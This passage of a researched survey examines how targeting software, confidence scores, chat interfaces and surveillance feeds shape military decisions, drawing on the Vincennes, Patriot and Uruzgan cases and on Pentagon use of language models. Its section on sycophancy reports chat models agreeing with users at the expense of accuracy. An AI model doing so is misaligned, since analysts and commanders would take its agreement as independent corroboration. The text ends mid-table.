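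After the experiment, the designers let the software find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, but removed the ranking. Cummings and Guerlain cite a similar recommendation from Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), who studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid performed better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show users the situation, not tell them what to do. A Tomahawk operator would then see each missile's fuel and warhead instead of an instruction to send a particular one.

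Even an imperfect aid can raise average accuracy. In the laboratory study *Automation*, which did not involve targets, people responded correctly to 88.67 percent of events with an aid and 83.68 percent without one. The aid was right about 88 percent of the time, so its users were about as accurate as the aid itself. This average counts all mistakes alike, but a commander would want to know separately how many launchers operators missed and how many civilian trucks they approved as targets.

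### When doing nothing means a strike

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, compared several levels of automation, including one that gave the operator a veto. The 12 participants were students, reserve-officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13.

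Three people used each version of the software. The manual version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the passive version showed it as a coloured timeline. The active version also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested which attacks to postpone. In the veto version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, but the operator had up to 30 seconds to stop it first.

During the sessions, chat messages cancelled some targets, and attacking a cancelled target counted as an error. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. The busy session had more opportunities for error (nominally 36 across the group, against 24), but the error rate per opportunity was still several times higher. The difference between the four versions was not statistically significant.

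Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless see automation bias in the veto group. These operators did best on questions about what was happening at the time, yet they let more wrong attacks go ahead than the passive and active groups. But the manual group, which had no automatic firing to rely on, also made more errors than those two groups. Each group had three people, so one inattentive person could produce such a pattern.

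If an operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, no missile leaves under consent, but under a veto the system fires and destroys the target. This argument against a veto doesn't depend on the experiment. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unacceptable where a wrong release would do very serious harm. Against an incoming missile, failing to fire can be the greater danger, because a crew that doesn't respond in time may lose the ship. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, also asks who is accountable under such designs and uses the term "moral buffer" for the reduced sense of responsibility that an interface can create.

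Consent and veto differ in their default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), 42 percent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 percent when they had to opt out. People may never have thought about organ donation, whereas an officer has orders and training, so the default could have a smaller effect in targeting.

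Even when a strike requires human consent, a screen can make approval the easiest response. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, gives the example of a system that takes one click to approve a target and five to question it. The formal default is still no strike, but an officer whose superior is waiting for results can't leave a queue of targets unanswered, and approval is the quickest way to clear it. Talbert gives no data on how much the extra clicks affect decisions.

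### Seeing the answer first

An initial number or answer pulls later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. People started from a number they knew was random and didn't move far enough away from it.

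An analyst who reads "missile launcher" before looking at the video could search for a launcher's features and stop after finding some, whereas one who looks first can compare the label with their own impression. Holbrook's students and the West Point cadets gave their own answers before receiving advice, but the Maven analyst sees the box and its label on the image. Those two experiments may therefore understate how much advice influences analysts in practice. However, Dobos's cadets saw labels from the start of each clip, and the labels had no detectable effect on them, so order cannot be the only factor. None of the three studies gave participants the same task in both orders.

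Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, suggests that a system should show its recommendation first but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. This would prevent the analyst from anchoring on the score, although they could still anchor on the recommendation.

### Scores and shading

A confidence score can seem to cover more than it does. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on a report it commissioned, gives the example of a system that is 85 percent confident that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank posing a threat, and recommends artillery as the best response. A classifier's score measures how well the vehicle matches the tanks in its training data. It doesn't measure whether the tank is a threat or whether artillery is the best response, but when the system presents everything in a single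 line of text, the 85 percent seems to support both.

An identification score can mislead a user who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and a model recognises 92 percent of launchers but wrongly flags 8 percent of everything else. It will flag about 9 launchers and 79 other vehicles, so only about one flag in ten is right. An interface could truthfully describe this model as 92 percent accurate, and an officer could easily take that to mean a flagged vehicle has a 92 percent chance of being a launcher.

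In Cummings and Mitchell's active version, shading highlighted the periods in which several drones would need attention at once and dimmed the rest of the timeline. Predictions for the next five minutes were very likely to come true and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less likely to, but the shading made them look alike. In the busy session, operators unexpectedly treated near and distant warnings as equally likely, spent their time asking for postponements, and scored lower than the other three groups. The active version also suggested postponements in words, so the experiment can't show how much the shading contributed to the lower scores.

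In both cases, the display doesn't show how much to trust each item. A general assurance, like the statement about testing that swayed the West Point cadets, wouldn't provide that information.

### What a shortlist leaves out

A ranked list affects the decision by leaving options out as well as by ordering the ones it shows. Suppose a system's shortlist includes the best target 80 percent of the time, and an officer choosing from it recognises that target in 95 percent of those cases. The officer then chooses the best target 76 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.95). Perfect judgement would raise this only to 80 percent, because in the remaining cases the best target is not on the list.

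Talbert calls the military form of this problem the triage trap. Software filters what the sensors collect, and the commander judges only what gets through. Under time pressure, the software may present a single "best" target, so the commander can only approve or refuse it instead of choosing among several. Military doctrine sets out who may decide and who may delegate, but Talbert argues that it is based on the assumption that the person deciding can see the alternatives.

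He distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, whereas in the triage trap the other targets never appear. Warning the commander to be sceptical can help with automation bias, but even a sceptical commander can't weigh a target that isn't on the screen. The remedy therefore has to change what the system displays, for example by requiring it to show competing hypotheses and uncertainty.

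The distinction is useful but less sharp than Talbert makes it, because automation bias also covers errors of omission. If an analyst with the full video looks only at the boxes and forwards only the boxed vehicles, the commander is in the triage trap. Both miss the same launcher, but only the analyst could have found it by looking harder.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which an AI system searched a hotel's camera feeds for one of the players. The player slipped out of a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system moved that camera down its list, below others with stronger matches. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a filter does less harm if people can go back to the discarded material and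 have some reason to.

Commanders have always depended on filtering, since a staff that presents three plans has dropped others. An operator also could not compare 128 missiles by hand in a few minutes. Cummings and Guerlain accepted letting software remove missiles without enough fuel, because that rule is simple and removes nothing the operator needs later. A filter for "most threatening vehicle" depends on a judgement that the software may get wrong, and an enemy can work out its criteria. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real weapons. Cummings's missile experiment does not test Talbert's argument, because the plain table and the ranked one contained the same candidates.

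### The same evidence in other words

In the classic experiment on framing, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme, although the outcomes were identical. Their explanation was that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

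Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call framing effects highly relevant to military decision support, but they cite the general literature and report no test of their own. The disease problem also isn't a close model of a strike approval, because one of its options has a certain outcome, while neither approving nor refusing a strike does.

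The following example is constructed, and no real system is the source of its wording. A file on a building contains a model's score of 92 percent, which past results have shown to be a fair estimate of the chance that such a match is correct. No second source has confirmed who uses the building, and an analyst last checked it three years ago. Two screens could present this file:

| Screen A | Screen B |
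|---|---|
| 92% match, hostile | 8% chance of error, identity unconfirmed, last checked three years ago |

The two percentages are equivalent, so if they alone changed the decision, that would be a framing effect like those Tversky and Kahneman found. The word "hostile" also changes the content, because it presents a probable match as an established fact about the people in the building. Screen A also omits the date, so its reader has no reason to ask for a new picture. Showing the date could have mattered at the school in Minab, where the target record had been wrong for about a decade.

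If officers approved fewer strikes with Screen B, either the wording or the added facts might be the cause. Researchers could find out which by showing both percentages with and without the date. They would also need to include targets that really are military, since Screen B might make officers refuse more strikes whatever the target. If nearly every entry in a database says "unconfirmed", officers may soon stop reading the word.

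### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about seven minutes after the crew detected the plane. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

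| | What the equipment registered | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to more than 13,000 feet when the ship fired | A descent towards the ship |
| Identity | A continuing reply in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, and one reply in Mode II | An Iranian F-14 fighter |

The misidentification began with a transponder, a device on an aircraft that answers radio queries with a code. An operator queried the airliner and once received a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The equipment accepted replies from a set distance, which did not follow the aircraft selected on the screen. The operator had left it set to the area around Bandar Abbas, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

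He announced an F-14 on the basis of a single doubtful reply. The crew entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, and everyone worked from that label. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his review that the announcement and the entry formed "a positive, authoritative identification".

Local orders also told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" by default, guidance that Crist's review said would be corrected. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the mistaken F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

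Each console showed the altitude on a small text readout. One crew member nevertheless kept reporting a descent, and an officer passed these reports to Rogers without looking at the readout directly in front of him. That officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The investigation attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people misperceive information that conflicts with what they expect. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while the Chairman doubted that it was decisive.

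The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also describes a fault in how the system numbered aircraft. Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, and was told it was descending. By then the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, so the answer correctly described the jet. The renumbering could explain that answer, but not why the crew member whose own readout showed a climb kept reporting a descent.

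The investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. In the Chairman's words, Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and people had to make that judgement. MiGFlug's *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy* makes the narrower claim that Aegis correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. This is closer to the record, although a Mode III code didn't prove that an aircraft was civilian.

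A crew member mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. Lawfare published the opposite account, in which Aegis made the error and the crew deferred to it. The clearest case of misplaced trust in Aegis occurred on another ship, the frigate USS Sides. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, its captain judged the aircraft to be an airliner but didn't pass this on, because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

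The Chairman found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended changes to its displays. He wanted the captain's large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives software development decisions a larger role, arguing that they were central to how software contributed to the accident.

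### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet. According to Talbert, the crews trusted the automated classification of the aircraft as threats over human observations that contradicted it. He doesn't count this as a triage trap, because the crews could see the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight.

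The inquiries also found other failures. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. Without the transponder's signal, even a sceptical crew would have had less evidence that could have corrected the system's label. Ding traces the computer's malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

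Air-defence crews still misidentify aircraft. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet they had identified as an anti-ship missile, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports.

The Patriot and Vincennes cases call for different habits. The Patriot crews, if Talbert is right, needed to doubt the machine's label and listen to people. The officer advising the captain of Vincennes needed to check the machine's altitude readout instead of relying on a colleague.

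## Does a chat interface affect judgement differently from a map or dashboard?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries read symbols and numbers on a display. Operators of newer command software can also use a conversational interface, or chat interface, where they type a question in ordinary language and a large language model writes the answer. A dashboard keeps charts, tables and maps in view, and users search it for themselves. Researchers have compared chat interfaces and dashboards directly, but in factory management rather than in war.

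### What language models do in command software

The specific uses that officials describe are mostly clerical. Captain Ryan Hetrick's task force builds tools for military units on Maven and on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models. One tool cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. To find out which waiver an applicant needs, Army recruiters ask a chatbot that draws its answers from approved guidance.

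Language models are also suited to summarising and drafting. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, about its possible military uses. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but many of its other proposals were less convincing under questioning. That model is now several generations old, so the test is weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

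Accounts of what language models do in targeting conflict, and most concern Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, discussed replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. His remarks come close to officially confirming that the military used the products there, but they don't establish what the products did.

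The more specific claims come from unnamed sources in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They say that analysts used Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, and that the data then went into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, who had seen a demonstration by Palantir, said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

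Defense One describes a narrower role for Claude. Citing Shashank Joshi, it reports that Claude helped to coordinate Maven's other modules but did not recommend targets directly, and it compares Claude to a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's work.

Both accounts could be true, since "identifying potential targets" might mean proposing a building for attack or only finding every report that mentions it. Even the second task matters, because a model that sorts and summarises reports on 200 buildings influences which of them an analyst looks at first.

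### The change of models

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). That week Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, became the second company, after Anthropic, to win approval for classified settings, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports.

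In August the Pentagon added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal serves 3 million military and civilian staff, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

It is unclear when Maven stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude about a week before the BBC's report in early October, and described it as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon then announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. An appeals court had upheld the designation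 on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both of them". His remark indicates that Maven users have tried Grok, but not that they used it to choose targets. He was a party to the dispute, and popularity and speed are poor guides to whether answers are correct.

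OpenAI's Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company says its role is to help inform such decisions. A model that drafts the brief a commander reads before approving a strike would seem to be allowed under those terms, so they don't settle how much the brief may influence the commander.

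Changing models also affects users, because an analyst who has learned over six months where one model tends to err may not know where the new one errs. Even the same model can vary, as Johansson and Riihonen found when they repeated a conversation on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason.

### From a question to an answer

When a user asks a question of a language model connected to a database, the software typically turns the question into one or more searches and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes a reply by predicting what text should come next. Information can be lost at any of these steps without any sign of this in the reply.

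The search behind a chat answer finds only what the databases contain and what the question leads it to look for. A map can show where drone coverage stops, but a chat answer about the same area can read just as smoothly whether it is based on twenty reports or one. Unless the software adds references, the reader can't tell which report each sentence came from.

The model can also make false statements, called hallucinations, in the same assured style as true ones. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that users mistake fluency and length for accuracy.

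A written answer also replaces the evidence behind it. On a dashboard, an analyst might notice that two reports disagree, but a summary may mention only the one that supports its conclusion. This resembles Talbert's triage trap, in which a commander can't weigh what the software has filtered out. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a possible case, in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system drew on intercepted signals and public sources, but the account doesn't specify whether it used a language model or what else the analysts saw.

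A conversational manner may invite trust as well, although it made little difference in Holbrook's second experiment.

### Two questions about one compound

The wording of a question can steer the answer even if the model makes no mistake. In a hypothetical example, a database holds 12 reports on a walled compound. Three describe armed men at the gate and a radio mast on the roof. Six describe a clinic that families visit in the mornings. The other three are more than a year old and are about a previous owner.

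| | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | What evidence shows that the enemy uses this compound as a command post? | Three reports describe armed men at the gate and a radio mast on the roof, which is consistent with a command post. |
| Neutral | Who uses this compound, and what is the evidence for and against each possibility? | Three reports describe armed men and a radio mast. Six describe a clinic that families visit in the mornings. Three older reports concern a previous owner. |

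The first answer is true and responds to the question, but it leaves out the clinic because the analyst asked only for evidence of a command post. A well-designed assistant might mention the clinic anyway. There is no public data on how often the models in military software do so.

A dashboard would list all 12 reports whatever the analyst suspected. The analyst could still read only the three that support the suspicion, but the other nine would stay on the screen, where a colleague might notice them.

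The risk grows when the answer moves up the chain of command. If the analyst pastes the first answer into a one-page brief, the commander reads a summary of the evidence without knowing that it answers a leading question. Chat has a form of framing that a map lacks, since the user's wording helps determine what the next reader sees.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the analyst writes, "I'm fairly sure this is a command post. Do you agree?" A sycophantic model might agree even with all 12 reports in its input. The earlier leading question narrowed the search, whereas sycophancy distorts the model's conclusion from the reports it has.

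Training can encourage chat models to agree with users, because developers adjust the models partly according to people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this behaviour in five AI assistants. It also found that people's ratings were more likely to favour a response that matched the user's views. The assistants tested are now old, so the results can't show how often current models do this.

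Sycophancy in a chat model could make an assessment look better supported than it is. For example, an analyst might suspect that a site is a command post, and the model might agree only because the analyst suggested it. If the commander is then told that the analyst and the AI reached the same assessment, he or she might reasonably treat that as corroboration.

Challenging a chat model's answer is not a reliable way to test it. Copilot first recommended language models for simulating an enemy's reactions, but when Johansson and Riihonen questioned it further, it replied that such models produce incorrect information and handle complex scenarios poorly. The second answer was sensible, but a model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged would have responded the same way. An analyst therefore can't tell from the change alone whether the model has corrected an error or abandoned a correct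 answer.

### Chat against dashboard in factory decisions

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial managers three tasks about a simulated factory. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both drawing on the same data. The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the tasks then became harder, requiring managers to combine more pieces of information.

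| Task | Accuracy with chat (out of 100) | Accuracy with dashboard (out of 100) | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93 | 86 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87 | 83 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47 | 50 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Across all three tasks, the difference in accuracy between the two interfaces was not statistically significant (p = .188). Chat was reliably faster only in the easy task. The paper is inconsistent about whether chat was also more accurate in that task. In its main analysis, the range for chat's accuracy advantage excludes zero, but its discussion cites a further check and concludes that neither interface was reliably more accurate in any single task.

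The managers who used chat reported less mental effort than those who used the dashboard (p < .001). The difference shrank as the tasks became harder, but the main estimates still show lower effort for chat in the hardest task, where chat users were no more accurate than dashboard users. Lower effort is welcome if it comes from less searching, but it could also be falsely reassuring, because someone who finds a problem easy has less reason to check the answer.

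After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act on the interface's information alone. Their ratings did not differ reliably between chat and dashboard (p = .438). On one of two additional questions, managers who used chat were more willing to rely on it after checking with another analytical tool (p = .009).

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same group, shows a similar split between liking chat and depending on it. Its 20 participants, 18 of them from computer science, used both a chat interface and a dashboard. Twelve rated chat more useful and two preferred the dashboard. When speed matters, 15 would choose chat and three the dashboard. When confidence matters, 18 would choose the dashboard and nobody chose chat alone.

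Participants explained their preference for the dashboard mainly by what they could inspect. One said that seeing the raw data on the dashboard gave them more confidence, and others tested the chatbot by asking the same question again. When asked separately which interface they felt confident in, participants split eight to eight. Their preference may therefore reflect how they think they should make important decisions more than how much they trusted either tool.

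Neither study measured whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes. The managers said what they intended to do, and the researchers did not plant wrong answers to see who would accept them. The order of the tasks was also fixed, so the dashboard users may have caught up partly because they had time to learn it.

### When the written answer is wrong

Liu and colleagues gave 77 people, recruited from two universities, a GPT-4 chat interface in which they had planted plausible misinformation. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip, and could use a search engine beside the chat. The researchers logged clicks, scrolling and typing, and measured how much of the misinformation appeared in each final answer.

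Participants who relied on the chat least tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who relied on it most tended to skip the careful reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the model's answers. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the statement.

This suggests that doubting a chatbot's answer may not help if the user only questions the chatbot again, as when an officer asks it whether it is sure instead of checking the satellite image. However, the study found correlations, so it doesn't establish that asking follow-up questions caused anyone to accept an error. The researchers also told participants to use the model and set time limits that made its help necessary, so the task itself required some reliance.

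*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, Wharton School, 2026) compared people with and without an AI assistant in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The experiments used reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Those with the assistant could choose whether to consult it, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave right or wrong answers.

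In the first experiment, the assistant's right answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and its wrong answers lowered it by 15, compared with working without the assistant. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The second experiment added a time limit. Right answers offset some of the harm from time pressure, while wrong answers still lowered accuracy. A third experiment offered payment and feedback for each puzzle, and the pattern persisted. Time pressure therefore can't fully explain why people followed wrong answers, since they also did so without it.

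If the gains and losses in the first experiment stayed constant, an assistant would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). Almost any current model would be worth consulting by that measure, but the measure, like the average in *Automation*, gives all errors equal weight.

### Stating uncertainty in words

A chat interface can show doubt in words, where a dashboard would use a score or a colour. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Their reliance on wrong answers fell but didn't disappear. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had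 a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

The more human phrasing was therefore the one that reduced reliance. Removing every "I" from a chatbot's messages to make it seem less human might also remove its most effective warning.

A hedge helps an analyst only if it appears on an answer that is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 30. The analyst checks the hedged answers against the original reports and accepts the rest. If the hedges track the model's errors fairly well, 15 of the 20 wrong answers might be among the 30, and the analyst can catch them. If the hedges fall at random, only about six will be. Liu and colleagues list poor calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, as a known weakness of this approach.

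Doubt about the model's answer is also different from doubt in the evidence. A source may report that a building is "possibly" a headquarters. The model can drop the word "possibly" when it shortens the report to a line in a brief, even if its high confidence that the report exists is justified.

### How far the civilian results carry over

None of these experiments tested trained operators using chat to decide on a strike, and none compared chat with a map for that purpose. The closest test is Holbrook's text condition, in which people read a machine's verdicts during a simulated mission but could not question it. Armed forces may have run closer tests without publishing them.

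Training could make operators more resistant than students. The West Point cadets seemed to be, but they could check the advice against a picture. An officer who reads a summary of 200 reports has no quick way to check it.

Workplace rules may also matter. One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wants people to learn the tools, and the rule doesn't require them to accept the output. But it makes consulting a model routine, whereas the Wharton participants could choose whether to use one.

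The percentages from the puzzle and factory studies are therefore weak predictors of what would happen in a headquarters. The effect of a leading question is more likely to apply there, because it depends on how the software searches as well as on who is reading. An experienced analyst might ask better questions, but would get the same limited answer as anyone else to a narrow question.

### Questioning the evidence

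The best argument for chat is that it lets a commander question evidence that a dashboard leaves unexplained. A target's entry on a dashboard may show a photograph, a label and a score. With chat, an officer could ask when a satellite took the photograph, whether a second source has identified the people inside, and what evidence contradicts the label. The answers may already be in the system, but spread across several windows or attached to another unit's report.

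Some of the factory evidence supports this. Participants in the smaller study described getting lost in the dashboard and taking notes to compare machines, and one said the chatbot could explain technical terms to a newcomer. Among the 134 managers, those who rated their data skills lowest scored about 12 points higher with chat than with the dashboard. This result is tentative because the planned comparison between people with high and low skills was not statistically significant.

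If a separate computer-vision model drew the box around a vehicle and labelled it, the language model behind the chat can retrieve the image and the score. But its account of why the vision model chose that label is a guess unless the vision software recorded its reasons. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion, and a fluent guess could similarly increase approvals without making the approved targets any sounder.

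The answer also has to be about the right object. An officer using a chat interface could ask about one building in a compound and get an answer about another, much like the track-number mix-up on the Vincennes. The officer might notice only if the reply also marked the building on a map.

At Minab, an officer might have exposed the outdated record by asking when anyone had last checked the building, if a database held the date. But the officer would have had to think to ask, which isn't necessary when the target's entry displays the date.

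## How do surveillance feeds and scores shape what operators believe?

What an officer learns from a chat interface or a target's entry on a dashboard depends on what sensors recorded about the people involved and what somebody concluded from it. Drones often film for hours. The camera can zoom in on one person or show a whole street, but not both at once. At night, crews use infra-red video, which shows people as warm shapes without faces or the colours of their clothes.

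Analysts watch a person over a long period to build a "pattern of life", a record of where the person goes, when, and whom they meet. They then judge whether the pattern resembles a fighter's. Phone data add where a handset has been and which numbers it has contacted. Software can combine these records into a score that ranks people by how closely they resemble known fighters.

Each step involves an inference, and the next person may see only its result. The examples in this table are constructed.

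| Source | What it records | What someone infers | What the next person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video | A warm shape holding something long | A man is carrying a rifle | "1 adult male, armed" |
| Pattern of life | A car stops at three houses | The driver is preparing an attack | "Suspicious route" |
| Phone data | A handset connects near a house | Its owner is at home | A named dot on a map |
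| Score | Records that resemble those of known fighters | This person is a fighter | "87/100" |

The last column doesn't show how certain the analyst was, so an officer who reads "armed" can't tell whether the analyst saw a rifle clearly or saw a long object and assumed it was a rifle because they expected one.

Uncertainty also grows with each inference behind a target on the map. Suppose a man on a list is 90 percent likely to be a fighter, his phone is 90 percent likely to be with him, and its signal is 90 percent likely to place it in the right house. If these chances are independent, there is only a 73 percent chance that all three are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but the map still shows one dot with one name.

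When sensor feeds are unclear, operators can fill in the gaps with what they expect to see. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. It contributed to two mistaken American strikes on civilians, in Uruzgan in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, and neither mistake depended on AI.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to search for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages in which Taliban fighters called for reinforcements. A gunship crew then spotted vehicles a few kilometres away. Later that morning, American helicopters destroyed a three-vehicle convoy carrying more than 30 civilians. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's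 *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

American personnel had tracked the convoy for more than four hours (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*). The ground commander couldn't see it. An air controller beside him spoke by radio to the pilot of a Predator drone, at an air base in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, typed their assessments to the pilot's crew in a chat room. The screeners couldn't speak to the controller, and he couldn't read the chat.

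*Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020), by the geographer Derek Gregory, reconstructs the morning from the files of Major General Timothy McHale's official investigation. The drone's camera operator had chosen to follow the lead pickup, so the video usually showed only that vehicle and part of the second. The people in the open back of the pickup were men. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, where the screeners could see passengers only if they got out.

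The controller and the pilot believed more than this evidence supported. The controller called the vehicles "bad" almost as soon as he heard about them. The pilot repeatedly reported "tactical movement", and later explained that he meant movement less random than he would expect from normal civilians. The phrase sounds like a description of something on the screen, but tactical manoeuvring was also one of the conditions for a pre-emptive strike, so the commander could mistake a legal conclusion for an eyewitness report.

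Once the crew suspected the passengers, it discounted innocent explanations for what it saw. The infra-red picture showed no rifles, but the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, as devout Muslims ordinarily do, the camera operator took it as a sign of the Taliban.

In more than three and a half hours, observers positively identified only three weapons, and they may have counted the same one more than once. Yet at 05:36 the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar logged a report that 43 to 55 armed people had been positively identified by drone, as Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts.

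### How "children" became "adolescent"

The same account follows the reports of children from the screeners' chat to the controller's radio.

| Time | Screeners | Drone crew |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 | At least one child near an SUV | Disputed the sighting among themselves |
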